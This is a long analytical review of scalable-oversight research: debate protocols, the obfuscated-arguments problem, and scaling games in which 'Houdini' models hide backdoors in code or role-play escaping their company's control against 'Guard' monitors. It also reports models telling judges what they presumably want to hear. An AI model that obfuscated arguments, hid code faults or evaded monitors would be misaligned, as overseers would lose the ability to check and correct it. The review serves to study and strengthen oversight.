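### Lies that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

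For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters, Alice and Bob, know that 8,051 is not prime. Alice claims that it is. If it had factors, one would have to be below 90, so she supports her claim with four others, that there is no factor from 2 to 22, from 23 to 44, from 45 to 66, or from 67 to 89. Only the last of these is false. Anyone can find the 83 here, but there is no known efficient way to factor a number with hundreds of digits, so with a number that large Bob would know that one of the four claims was false but could only guess which.

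Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is unusually hard. They worry more about arguments that look ordinary, and give a general recipe for building them. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and argues for two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". The first step is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The liar can split each step in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

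Checking steps at random barely helps the judge. Suppose the judge starts by thinking that a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. After checking 100 random steps and finding no error, the judge should be only 52.6% confident that the argument is sound. The honest debater also can't easily stand out by being brief. Two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote had around 20 to 30 steps before they were half finished, and many of the steps could each have undermined the whole case if wrong.

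Obfuscation could flatten or reverse the slope. In the prime-counting game, raising Bob's chance of picking the right half from 99% to 99.9% raises his chance of catching the lie from 82% to 98%. But the same increase in skill might let Alice hide her error so well on some questions that Bob can only guess. If she can do this on one question in six, Bob's gain disappears, and if she can do it more often, he catches fewer lies than before. The danger is greatest at high skill, because the honest side has little left to gain while the liar may still be finding new questions to obfuscate.

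The short debates on QuALITY leave little room for obfuscation, so the upward trend there is weak evidence against it. The evidence that obfuscation is common is also limited. The physics debates were between people, and a commenter who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to stop the liar from leaving anything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater writes out the complete argument and the other points to a supposed mistake. The judge checks only the disputed step. In the factoring example, Alice would have to write out her check of every possible factor. The trick fails for a very large number because she couldn't finish.

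The protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, polynomial in the size of the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

Another version uses probabilities because human judgements vary. Suppose a model is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out as flawed. It must predict what share of human raters would agree, say three-quarters. If the opponent objects, raters examine the study, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

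The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **A complete written argument:** people could, with enough time, check every step.
- **Good predictions:** the debaters know very accurately how people would judge each step.
- **Limited sensitivity:** small changes in how people judge the steps have only a limited effect on the conclusion.
- **Reliable people:** human judgement, averaged over raters, counts as the truth.

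A fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. With the paper's constants, even an argument with low sensitivity would require millions of samples to settle one disputed step, because the judge must detect very small errors in the predicted probability. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than a practical system would need, but they show how far the theorem is from a usable procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check their main theorem on varying judgements. This makes the mathematics more certain, but it doesn't establish whether language models meet the assumptions.

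### Estimating where the flaw might be

Writing everything out gives up much of the appeal of debate, which was that the judge and debaters could examine only a small part of an enormous argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep that benefit. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, but no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that claim until it reaches one a person can judge.

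In the factoring example, Bob knows that one of the four claims is false but not which one, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true. Suppose a person can now check whichever claim Alice picks. If she says that 75% is too low, her score is

1 − 0.75 = 0.25 if the claim is true, and 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 if it is false.

If Alice can't tell which claim is false either, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, which averages to zero. Bob's ignorance doesn't hurt him as long as Alice is equally ignorant. If Alice is honest and knows that all her claims are true, she can profit whenever Bob gives them low probabilities.

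The formal guarantee has two parts. Let d be the number of levels of splitting and ρ (rho) a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors. An honest prover who can answer every smaller claim, and whose argument is stable enough, has an expected payoff of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold the average payoff to at most

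(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but the theorem limits how much more. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one could.

Stability is the most demanding assumption. It requires that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. For the claim that most studies support the drug, ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study changes the verdict at most 4% of the time. But if an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the argument fail every time.

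The estimator also needs much more computation when arguments are sensitive. The limit on its computation grows with 1/η², and η must be small compared with the honest prover's payoff. With three levels of splitting, raising ρ from 4 to 10 raises that limit about 1,500-fold. Each extra claim per split multiplies it by at least eight.

If an argument isn't stable, the protocol rejects it even when it is true. That is safer than accepting a lie, but it could rule out many of the long arguments that honest experts need. Judge accuracy could still stop rising with skill, and more of the mistakes would then be true arguments that were rejected.

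An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error. Both papers support their protocols with proofs rather than experiments on language models. The theorems don't cover the debates in the QuALITY tournament, where models exchanged short speeches, so they don't show whether the rising line would continue.

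### Persuasion that follows belief

A debater can only use the truth to its advantage if it knows it. In the subjective debates run by Carro and colleagues, mentioned earlier, all four models did better when they argued for what they believed, which suggests that persuasiveness follows a model's beliefs. The debates used the 145 questions, out of 300, on which every model gave consistent answers, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, o3 had a rating of 111, Claude Sonnet 4 had 13, GPT-4o had −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.

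The advantage of arguing for a belief did not clearly grow with skill. When debaters took turns, it was relatively small both for o3, the strongest model, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest. Four models are too few to rule out a trend, but the study does not support the idea that stronger debaters find it relatively harder to argue against their beliefs.

The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the advantage. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, regardless of who was arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, which is plausible for models with similar training, the side the debaters believed in would win more often even if they argued both sides equally well.

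If a debater's belief is false, the same advantage works against the truth. Let b be the share of questions on which the model's belief is correct, and w the chance that the side it believes in wins when it debates a copy of itself. Judge accuracy is then

b × w + (1 − b) × (1 − w).

If the judge picks the answer the model believes 64% of the time (w = 64%), accuracy is 61% when the model is right on 90% of questions, but 44% when it is right on only 30%. Raising w to 80% changes these figures to 74% and 38%. A higher w therefore improves accuracy only when the model is right on more than half of the questions. Accuracy could rise with debater strength simply because stronger models know more, and the trend could reverse on questions where they share a misconception.

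Debaters may not choose to be honest even when they are free to. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody has to lie in their version of debate, because debaters choose their own answers. But when Carro and colleagues let models choose a side and described a judge likely to disagree with them, the models often defended the judge's presumed opinion instead of their own.

### Advocates in hard legal cases

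Persuasiveness can also make a difference where there is no agreed truth. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. The researchers randomly assigned the models to sides and showed the arguments to 20 versions of model judges.

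The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge, whereas each would have won about half if only the merits of the cases mattered. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of roughly 90 to 390 points, about as wide as the whole range in the QuALITY tournament. Rating gaps can therefore be large even when neither side has a demonstrably correct answer.

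Some of the difference came from legal substance. Advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat copies of themselves without one in all eight comparisons, though only one difference was statistically significant on its own. Other results suggest the judges also responded to things that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of the parties changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. The model judges ranked GPT-5.1 highest and GPT-4o last. Two law graduates who compared the arguments also ranked GPT-5.1 highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o last. The graduates' judgments are not a firm standard either, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

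These results show that a higher rating is not in itself evidence of a greater ability to defend the truth. They don't show that stronger advocates make judges less accurate, because Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases without clear answers and paired different models. If two copies of the strongest advocate had argued against each other, their skill might have cancelled out.

### Would the advantage survive without honesty training?

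Honesty training may account for some of the correct-answer advantage, because it may make models worse at defending false answers. It could also make the advantage grow with ability. Stronger models more often know which answer is correct, so they more often know when they are defending a false one, and knowing this may weaken their arguments. If it does, developers could not assume that a model that had learned to deceive would show the same advantage.

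Three results suggest that the honest side's advantage doesn't come only from honesty training. The search program in the digit experiment had no such training, and the honest side still won most of the time, although neither side could lie about a pixel. In Michael and colleagues' study, skilled human debaters tried to win with whichever answer they were given, and judges were still right 84% of the time. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win from both sides on QuALITY, judge accuracy rose slightly. It should have fallen if the advantage depended on a reluctance to lie. In all three cases, though, the debaters could show the judge real evidence from a source the judge couldn't see.

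Without honesty training, debaters would probably still do better when arguing for the correct answer on tasks like QuALITY, but by a smaller margin. On tasks where the judge already sees everything, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer could be much smaller, because debaters would have no hidden evidence to reveal and the incorrect side would concede less often. It is harder to predict whether the advantage would grow with skill. Researchers could test this by repeating the tournament with the helpful-only models described earlier and checking that each one really tries to win when it has the wrong answer.

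## How does success in a single step of oversight scale across different games?

Debate is only one way for a weaker model to check a stronger one, and results from different methods are hard to compare. In work presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Engels and colleagues put several methods on one scale by treating each as a game between two players. The Guard is the overseer, the Houdini is the system that tries to defeat oversight, and one of them wins each game. Engels and colleagues had models play four such games in both roles to find out how quickly each role's success rises with a model's general ability.

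In Debate, more capable judges did better as Guards, but more capable debaters did no better as Houdinis. Engels and colleagues call this result promising. It seems to conflict with the QuALITY tournament, where stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy.

### Two ratings for every model

For each game, every model plays Guard against every model as Houdini, including a copy of itself. With 14 models, this gives 196 pairings, and the Guard's win rate is recorded for each. A program then fits two Elo ratings to each model, one for each role, so 28 ratings summarize the 196 win rates.

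If Guard A wins 64% of its games against Houdini X and 50% against Houdini Y, A's rating is 100 points above X's and level with Y's. If Guard B wins 76% against X, it is 200 points above X and therefore 100 above Y, so the Elo formula predicts that B will beat Y 64% of the time. Such predictions would be wrong if a Houdini were unusually good against one particular Guard.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) had good results with a similar model in a three-player version of the party game Mafia. It gave each of ten language models separate scores for deceiving, detecting deception and disclosing what they knew. On 140 combinations of language models not used for fitting, the predicted win rates had a squared error 76.6% lower than a random baseline, which suggests that one score per role can capture much of what happens in such a game.

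The Guard and Houdini ratings are domain Elos, which measure skill in one role of one game. For general Elo, Engels and colleagues use scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The 14 models they list range from Llama 3.2 3B, at 1103, to a version of ChatGPT-4o, at 1377. A gap of 274 points means voters would prefer the top model to the bottom one about 83% of the time.

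### A floor, a slope and a ceiling

Engels and colleagues expect domain Elo to depend on general Elo in three stages. A model that can't follow the rules gains nothing from being slightly more able. Above some threshold g1, extra ability improves its play. Above a second threshold g2, it already plays as well as the game allows. If g is general Elo, the curve is

domain Elo = floor, if g ≤ g1

domain Elo = floor + α × (g − g1), if g1 < g < g2

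domain Elo = ceiling, if g ≥ g2

where α = (ceiling − floor) / (g2 − g1). They call this a "double ReLU", after a function common in neural networks that is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. Subtracting one such function from another gives the three-part curve.

With a floor of 1000, a ceiling of 1300 and thresholds at 1150 and 1350, α is 1.5. Between the thresholds, a model that gains 100 points of general Elo gains 150 points of game Elo, enough to raise its win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 70%. Outside the thresholds, the same gain in general Elo would not change its game Elo. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the straight middle section is a simplification.

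Fourteen points may show only part of the curve, so the researchers used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to choose between a straight line and versions that level off. AIC scores each model on how closely it fits the data, with a fixed penalty for each extra parameter. In an ordinary least-squares fit to 14 points, an extra parameter improves the score if it reduces the squared error by more than about 13%. This threshold is fairly low, so a bend in one of these lines is weaker evidence of a real plateau than it may appear.

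Engels and colleagues checked the full curve with Counting-to-21. Two players take turns counting upwards, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending every turn on 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever the opponent adds, the first player can bring the total for the two turns to five. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers ran the programs against each other. The ratings went through all three stages, staying flat at first, then rising, then levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. At the top of the curve, the first player had the expected advantage.

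Some weaker models did not fit the curve, possibly because Arena scores partly reflect what people like rather than ability. A more basic limitation is that this game was bound to have a ceiling, since it has a perfect strategy that is short enough to write down. The result confirms that the method can recover a three-stage curve where one exists, but it doesn't show where the ceiling lies in a game about deception, or whether current models are near it.

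### What the two slopes do to the odds

Suppose a Guard has general Elo g and faces a Houdini that is Δ points more capable. On the sloped part of both curves, write m_G and m_H for the two slopes, and b for the Guard's lead in domain Elo when both players have general Elo 1100. The Guard's lead over its actual opponent is then

b + (m_G − m_H) × (g − 1100) − m_H × Δ.

The last term is the penalty for the gap in ability, and it depends only on the Houdini slope. The middle term shows what happens as both players improve together. The table applies the formula to invented slopes, with b set to zero. In the first two columns of results, the Houdini is 200 points more capable than the Guard. In the last column, the Guard stays at 1100 while the Houdini reaches 1500.

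| Guard slope | Houdini slope | Guard 1100, Houdini 1300 | Guard 1300, Houdini 1500 | Guard 1100, Houdini 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 76% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 24% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 24% | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 24% | 9% | 9% |

This is why Engels and colleagues recommend looking for games with a steep Guard slope, a shallow Houdini slope, and a head start for the Guard. But as the last column shows, a steep Guard slope helps only if the overseer improves. When the overseer is a person, or a trusted model that nobody upgrades, only the Houdini slope and the head start matter.

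### Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent. Copies of the Guard model play the villagers, and the Houdini model plays the opponent, who removes one villager each night. Each day, all surviving players talk and then vote to expel someone. The villagers win if they expel the opponent, and the opponent wins if only one villager is left. The Guard and Houdini lines both rose with general ability, and the Guard line was steeper.

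The raw win rate in Mafia should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If the game starts at night, the villagers get at most two votes, the first with five players left and the second with three. If both votes expelled someone at random, the villagers would win 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3), or about 47% of games. The Guard line may also be steeper partly because an upgrade to the Guard model improves five players at once. Engels and colleagues tried only this line-up and warn that others could scale differently.

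In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program without making it fail its tests, and the Guard reviews the result. The programs came from 225 competition-level problems, and the Guard's verdict was the majority of five readings. Guards started well ahead, and even the best Houdinis won little more than half of their games against the weakest Guards. But the Houdini line was steeper and the Guard line was nearly flat, so they would eventually cross if both continued.

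More capable Houdinis were better at producing an altered program that met the game's requirements, but not at hiding faults. Guards caught valid entries about as often as before. The Houdini's win rate is the share of problems on which it produces a valid entry multiplied by the share of valid entries that the Guard misses. If the Guard always misses half of the valid entries, a Houdini that goes from 30% valid entries to 60% doubles its win rate from 15% to 30%, gaining about 150 rating points without getting better at deception. But its win rate can never pass 50%. Unless later models also learn to hide faults better, the steep Houdini line should therefore flatten, and extending it in a straight line would exaggerate the danger.

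The scoring also seems to make Guards look better than they are. In the procedure Engels and colleagues describe, the Guard reviews only programs that contain a fault, so a Guard that flagged everything would always win, even though it would be useless as a reviewer. Adding clean programs could change the Guard line.

Wargames is a five-turn role-play in which one model, the Houdini, plays an AI system trying to escape its company's control, and another, the Guard, plays the monitor trying to contain it. Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates and decides at the end who has won. Each pair of models played 50 games, so each win rate has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play and was left out. Guard ratings rose with general ability. The paper describes the Houdini ratings as mostly constant, while the forum summary by Engels and colleagues says they rose, but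 more slowly and less cleanly than the Guard ratings.

The Houdini trend may be weak because all the models used much the same mix of strategies. Engels and colleagues made the rules stricter, hoping that more capable Houdinis would then do better, but the trend hardly changed. The narrator may also have weakened the trend. It invented the same named scientist in about 12% of games, which suggests that its own habits, and not only the players' plans, shaped the stories. A narrator that can't distinguish a good plan from a mediocre one would weaken the trend for either role. However, more capable Guards did perform better, so the narrator must have rewarded some differences between plans.

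| Game | Guard ratings as general ability rises | Houdini ratings as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rise, more steeply | Rise |
| Debate (TruthfulQA) | Rise | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rise slightly, from a higher start | Rise more steeply |
| Wargames | Rise | Mostly flat |

### Who wins a debate?

In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdini. Engels and colleagues used Kenton and colleagues' prompts and 20 questions from each of four datasets. Two of these, QuALITY and BoolQ, include a text hidden from the judge, while TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA do not. The judge's rating rose with general ability on every dataset except BoolQ, where it was nearly flat, and the trend was noisier on PrOntoQA. The debaters' ratings were roughly flat on all four.

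The paper doesn't explicitly define a Houdini win in this game, and the meaning is less obvious than in the other games. Each entry in the results table pairs one judge model with one debater model, so both debaters must be copies of the same model. Engels and colleagues also describe better Guards as better at finding the correct argument. It follows that the Guard wins when the judge picks the correct answer, and the Houdini wins when the judge picks the incorrect one.

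Under that scoring, one copy of the Houdini model argues for the falsehood and tries to defeat the Guard, which is the judge, while the other argues for the truth and tries to help the Guard. General gains in persuasiveness therefore cancel out, as in any self-play debate. In Mafia or Wargames, by contrast, every move the Houdini makes is directed against the Guard.

The first section used the Elo formula to predict self-play accuracy from the debater's correct-answer advantage, A. Here a correct judgment counts as a Guard win, so the formula uses the Guard's rating minus the Houdini's, G − H. The two predictions are equal when H = G − A. For a given judge, a debater's Houdini rating therefore falls by one point for every point its correct-answer advantage rises. A flat Houdini line means the advantage stayed the same as models became more capable.

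So the flat line is partly a product of the design, and Engels and colleagues call it an expected result of debate's adversarial nature. The design doesn't force the line to be flat, though. The line would have risen if capable models were especially good at defending falsehoods and fallen if they were especially good at defending the truth, but neither effect was large enough to see.

The flat line is reassuring only while the honest debater is as strong as the dishonest one. That is a narrower finding than the one Engels and colleagues draw from it, that a specialised overseer might stay effective against extremely persuasive agents. Suppose a hypothetical weaker model is rated 100 when it defends the correct answer and 0 when it defends the incorrect one, while a stronger model is rated 300 and 200. Both models are rated 100 points higher when defending the correct answer, so the judge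 is right 64% of the time when either debates itself, and the two have equal Houdini ratings. But if the stronger model lies and the weaker one defends the truth, the judge is right only 36% of the time. Engels and colleagues also set aside the possibility that both debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

The rising Guard line may not mean that stronger judges are better at judging debates, because the experiment reports no baseline for judges answering without a debate. On TruthfulQA, a more capable judge will already know more of the answers. If judges relied entirely on their own knowledge, their rating would still rise with general ability and the debaters' line would be flat, as in the graph. QuALITY is better evidence that judges improved at judging, since they couldn't read the stories. But BoolQ also hid the text from the judge, and even the Guard line hardly rose there.

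### The tournament's rising line

In their forum summary, Engels and colleagues call the debate result similar to that of Khan and colleagues. More capable judges were more accurate in both studies, but the results for debaters differ. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the correct-answer advantage grew with the debater's rating. Because H = G − A, that growth would appear in the newer framework as a falling Houdini line. Whether stronger debaters raise accuracy or make no difference therefore depends on whether that line falls or stays flat.

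The framework's three-part curve requires the ceiling to be higher than the floor, so only the plain straight line can slope downwards. When Engels and colleagues calculated the odds for chains of overseers, they raised slightly negative slopes to zero because they considered them noise around a flat line. That is sensible for Mafia, since it would be odd for greater ability to make a model worse at hiding. In Debate, however, the tournament would lead us to expect a negative slope, which would be good for oversight.

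Most of the disagreement probably arises because the studies defined a stronger debater differently. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the reading task itself. Their tournament treated GPT-4-Turbo with one draft and GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts as different debaters, but the two would have the same general Elo. The Arena measures how much people like a model's answers to everyday requests. A model could climb that ranking without getting better at finding the passage in a story that settles a question, and the tournament's best debaters stood out most clearly for their better use of evidence.

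The choice of task explains part of the rest. The main graph in Engels and colleagues uses TruthfulQA, where nothing is hidden from the judge. Stronger debaters also made little difference on such tasks in 2024. But the debaters' line was flat on QuALITY too, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

The judges differed too. The tournament's main results used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, whereas a Houdini rating combines debates across all the judges, including ones as weak as Llama 3.2 3B. Very weak judges often can't use the arguments they read. If half the judges ignored the debate, an eight-point gain in accuracy among the other half would appear as a four-point gain overall.

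Finally, 20 questions per dataset is a small sample. If every pairing debated each question once, each debater's rating on a dataset is based on 280 verdicts from 14 judges. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is at least 2.7 percentage points, and it is higher in practice because the verdicts all concern the same 20 questions. An improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75% would lower a Houdini rating by only 44 points, on a graph with a vertical range of about 600. A trend across 14 debaters is easier to detect than a difference between two, so the flat line is evidence against a steep rise or fall. But it doesn't rule out a rise in accuracy of a few percentage points, which is about what Arnesen and colleagues found when they trained debaters on QuALITY.

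The tournament is therefore still the better evidence about persuasive debaters on QuALITY. In the newer study, a higher Arena score alone didn't bring the same benefit, so developers who replace their debaters with a generally better model may not get more accurate verdicts.

### Old models, a rough scale and obedient adversaries

All four sets of curves are based on 14 models that span 274 Arena points and date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since replaced them. None is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such training could affect the two roles differently, for instance by helping a reviewer trace a program more than it helps a debater sound convincing, but we can't tell from these curves whether it does.

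Engels and colleagues accept that Chatbot Arena scores are a rough measure of general ability. Random errors in the scores would make every fitted slope shallower than the true one, for both Guards and Houdinis, so they may explain some of the flatness. The effects of systematic errors are harder to predict. For example, people may vote for confident, fluent answers, and those qualities could help a debater or a Mafia player more than a code reviewer.

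The Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to deceive. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models for the role, but they couldn't fine-tune many of them because they were proprietary. They note that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. The solvers and critics described earlier, which learned in training to exploit their judges, give some reason to take that seriously. The Houdini line is flat for prompted models, but it might not stay flat for models trained to deceive.

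Guards may not improve in a straight line either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as judges on four datasets, keeping the answers under review fixed. Between adjacent model sizes, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust gain. This fits a curve that levels off early, although several small gains, each too uncertain to detect, could still add up to a large one. The judges rated finished answers, with no opponent trying to fool them.

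The ratings also don't show how well a person would play as Guard. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes this point about an earlier arena for games like Mafia, where language models played only one another. Such ratings are relative to the other models in the pool, so they can't be compared with human skill. To place people on these curves, researchers would have to include them as players in the same games.

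Later work has mostly cited the framework without testing it. *Confirmation bias* and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both mention it only as research on how oversight scales. Nobody seems to have refitted the curves with newer models or published a detailed critique. For Debate, a rerun could settle much of the disagreement with the tournament at modest cost. It would record each judge's answer before the debate and plot the results against the debaters' win rates in cross-play as well as their Arena scores.

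## Can a chain of overseers supervise a much stronger system?

Where Houdinis improve with general ability, a weak Guard is unlikely to beat a much stronger Houdini. Developers might do better by working up to the strong system in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer in the next stage. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls it bootstrapping. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that the approach is attractive because people don't have to supervise superhuman systems by themselves if each system can reliably align the next one.

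Engels and colleagues did not run such a chain. They calculated its odds from the ratings in their four games.

### Multiplying the odds

The calculation uses the slopes of the Guard and Houdini lines and two gaps between the starting Guard and the target Houdini. The general gap, Dg, is the Houdini's general Elo minus the Guard's. The domain gap, Dd, is the Houdini's rating at the game minus the Guard's.

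A chain of n steps divides the general gap equally. If the gap is 400 points and n is 2, the starting Guard oversees a model 200 points above it, and that model then oversees the target. The Guard has to win every game, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. When both slopes are 1, every game in the chain has the same odds, and the chance of winning them all is

p(n) = (1 + 10^((Dd − Dg + Dg/n)/400))^(−n).

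Suppose Dg is 400 and Dd is 0. The target is then far more capable than the starting Guard in general, but no better at this game.

| Steps | General gap per step | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but give the chain more chances to fail. In this example, a Guard leads a Houdini of equal general ability by 400 points, so it wins at most 91% of its games, no matter how small the steps are. Beyond two steps, the extra games lower the chain's chance of success more than the smaller gaps raise it.

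Some evidence from training suggests that small gaps between overseer and system help. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a weaker model's preferences improved a stronger model's alignment more when the two were close in size. The stronger model's size also mattered, since going from 3 to 7 billion parameters gave larger gains than going from 1.5 to 3 billion.

### The best number of steps

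No simple formula gives the best n in general, but Engels and colleagues worked out three special cases for slopes of 1.

If the game is extremely easy for the Guard, the best number of steps, n, approaches Dg × ln(10)/400, which makes each step about 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, that is 8.6 steps, or nine in practice. If the game is extremely hard for the Guard, a single step is best, because the Guard will probably lose each extra game.

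A single step is also best when the two gaps are equal. Guards and Houdinis of the same general ability are then equally good at the game, so even a tiny step is no better than a coin toss. With both gaps at 400, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps 5.8%. In their numerical tests, one step also appeared best whenever the domain gap was the larger of the two. (For other slopes, the boundary is where the domain gap equals the general gap times the average slope.)

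Chains can help a lot when Guards have a large advantage. With a general gap of 1,500 points and a domain gap of 500, the formula gives oversight a 5% chance of success with one step and a 93% chance with nine. But this requires Guards to lead equally capable Houdinis by 1,000 points, enough to win 99.7% of games against them.

Engels and colleagues also report that a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the domain gap stays the same. Holding the domain gap fixed amounts to assuming that Guards' head start grows with the general gap, so the result doesn't mean that stronger systems are easier to oversee. If the head start stays at 400 points, as in the table, and the target moves from 400 to 800 points above the starting Guard, the best chain's chance of success falls from 58% to 33%.

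### The estimates at 400 points

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted slopes from their four games in the calculation. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point gap means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The table gives their estimates for the best number of steps at that gap. The last two columns, which are not theirs, show how often a Guard that guessed would succeed.

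| Game | Estimated success at 400 points | Guessing, one step | Guessing, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% | 25% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | About 47% | About 22% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | At least 50% | At least 25% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | No clear equivalent | No clear equivalent |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the other games' rates but barely better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Engels and colleagues make this point, but later readers can easily miss it. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations, summarises the result as success rates below 52% at a 400-point gap. That is true of all four games, but it omits that the 52% figure comes from a game with a 50% baseline and that the other three rates are 13.5% or less.

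Engels and colleagues add that random players almost never win the other games. That seems wrong for Guards in Mafia and Backdoor Code. Villagers voting at random would win about 47% of Mafia games, as calculated earlier. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer who tossed a coin would catch half of the faulty programs, and would also win whenever the Houdini failed to produce a valid one. The estimate for Backdoor Code, with either one step or two, is therefore well below what guessing would achieve. A clever opponent can push a Guard below chance, but a developer who knew this was happening could replace the Guard's verdicts with coin tosses. The low figures may reflect the extension of the fitted lines more than how badly oversight would go.

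Success falls further as the gap grows. In their forum summary, Engels and colleagues say that success quickly drops to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. That can't be true of Debate, because its curve in the paper settles near 50%.

### Why a chain can't help in Debate

If the Houdini slope is exactly zero, every debater is equally hard to judge. The starting judge then has the same chance of winning the first game in a chain as it would against the target directly, and any later games can only reduce the chance of winning them all. One step is therefore always best, and the chance of success doesn't depend on the gap. A stronger judge would do better, but a chain provides one only after the weak judge has won a game as hard as the final one.

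Engels and colleagues found a roughly flat line for debaters and set slightly negative slopes to zero. Yet they list Debate among the games where the best number of steps increases with the gap, and explain that more steps help because the Guard line is steep. They also say in the abstract that success rates decline for stronger systems. Neither statement fits a slope of exactly zero, unless "increases" includes staying at one step throughout. Perhaps the slope they used for Debate was slightly above zero.

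A slightly positive Houdini slope would hardly change the practical conclusion for a 400-point gap. Suppose a single step succeeds 51.7% of the time and the Houdini slope is 0.1. Halving the gap makes the first opponent 20 points weaker and raises the judge's chance against it to 54.6%. For the chain to match a single step, the second judge would then have to win about 95% of the time, which requires a Guard slope of roughly 2.5.

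With a flat Houdini line, 51.7% is just the fitted accuracy of the judge that starts the chain. A more capable starting judge would score higher on the same curves. The estimate therefore shows that a very weak judge gains little from debate, which other experiments had already found, and shows almost nothing about chains.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The 14 models behind the curves span 274 points of general Elo, so every estimate for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. Even if the chain started with the weakest model, the target would be 126 points above the strongest.

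Engels and colleagues assume that the sloped part of each curve continues indefinitely, although their three-part curve has a ceiling. A ceiling could change the odds in either direction. If Guards level off first, more capable Guards play the game no better, so extra steps stop helping. If Houdinis level off first, the chain only has to reach that point, because its last Guard then has the same odds against any stronger Houdini. The second case is plausible for Backdoor Code, where more capable Houdinis were no better at hiding faults.

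### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the result of one game does not affect the next. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or shrink.

Shared weaknesses can help a chain, because it has to win every game and so does better when its failures coincide. In the two-step example, each game has a 76% chance of success. The chain succeeds 57.7% of the time if the two Guards fail independently, up to 76% if the same circumstances defeat both, and only 52% if their failures never coincide.

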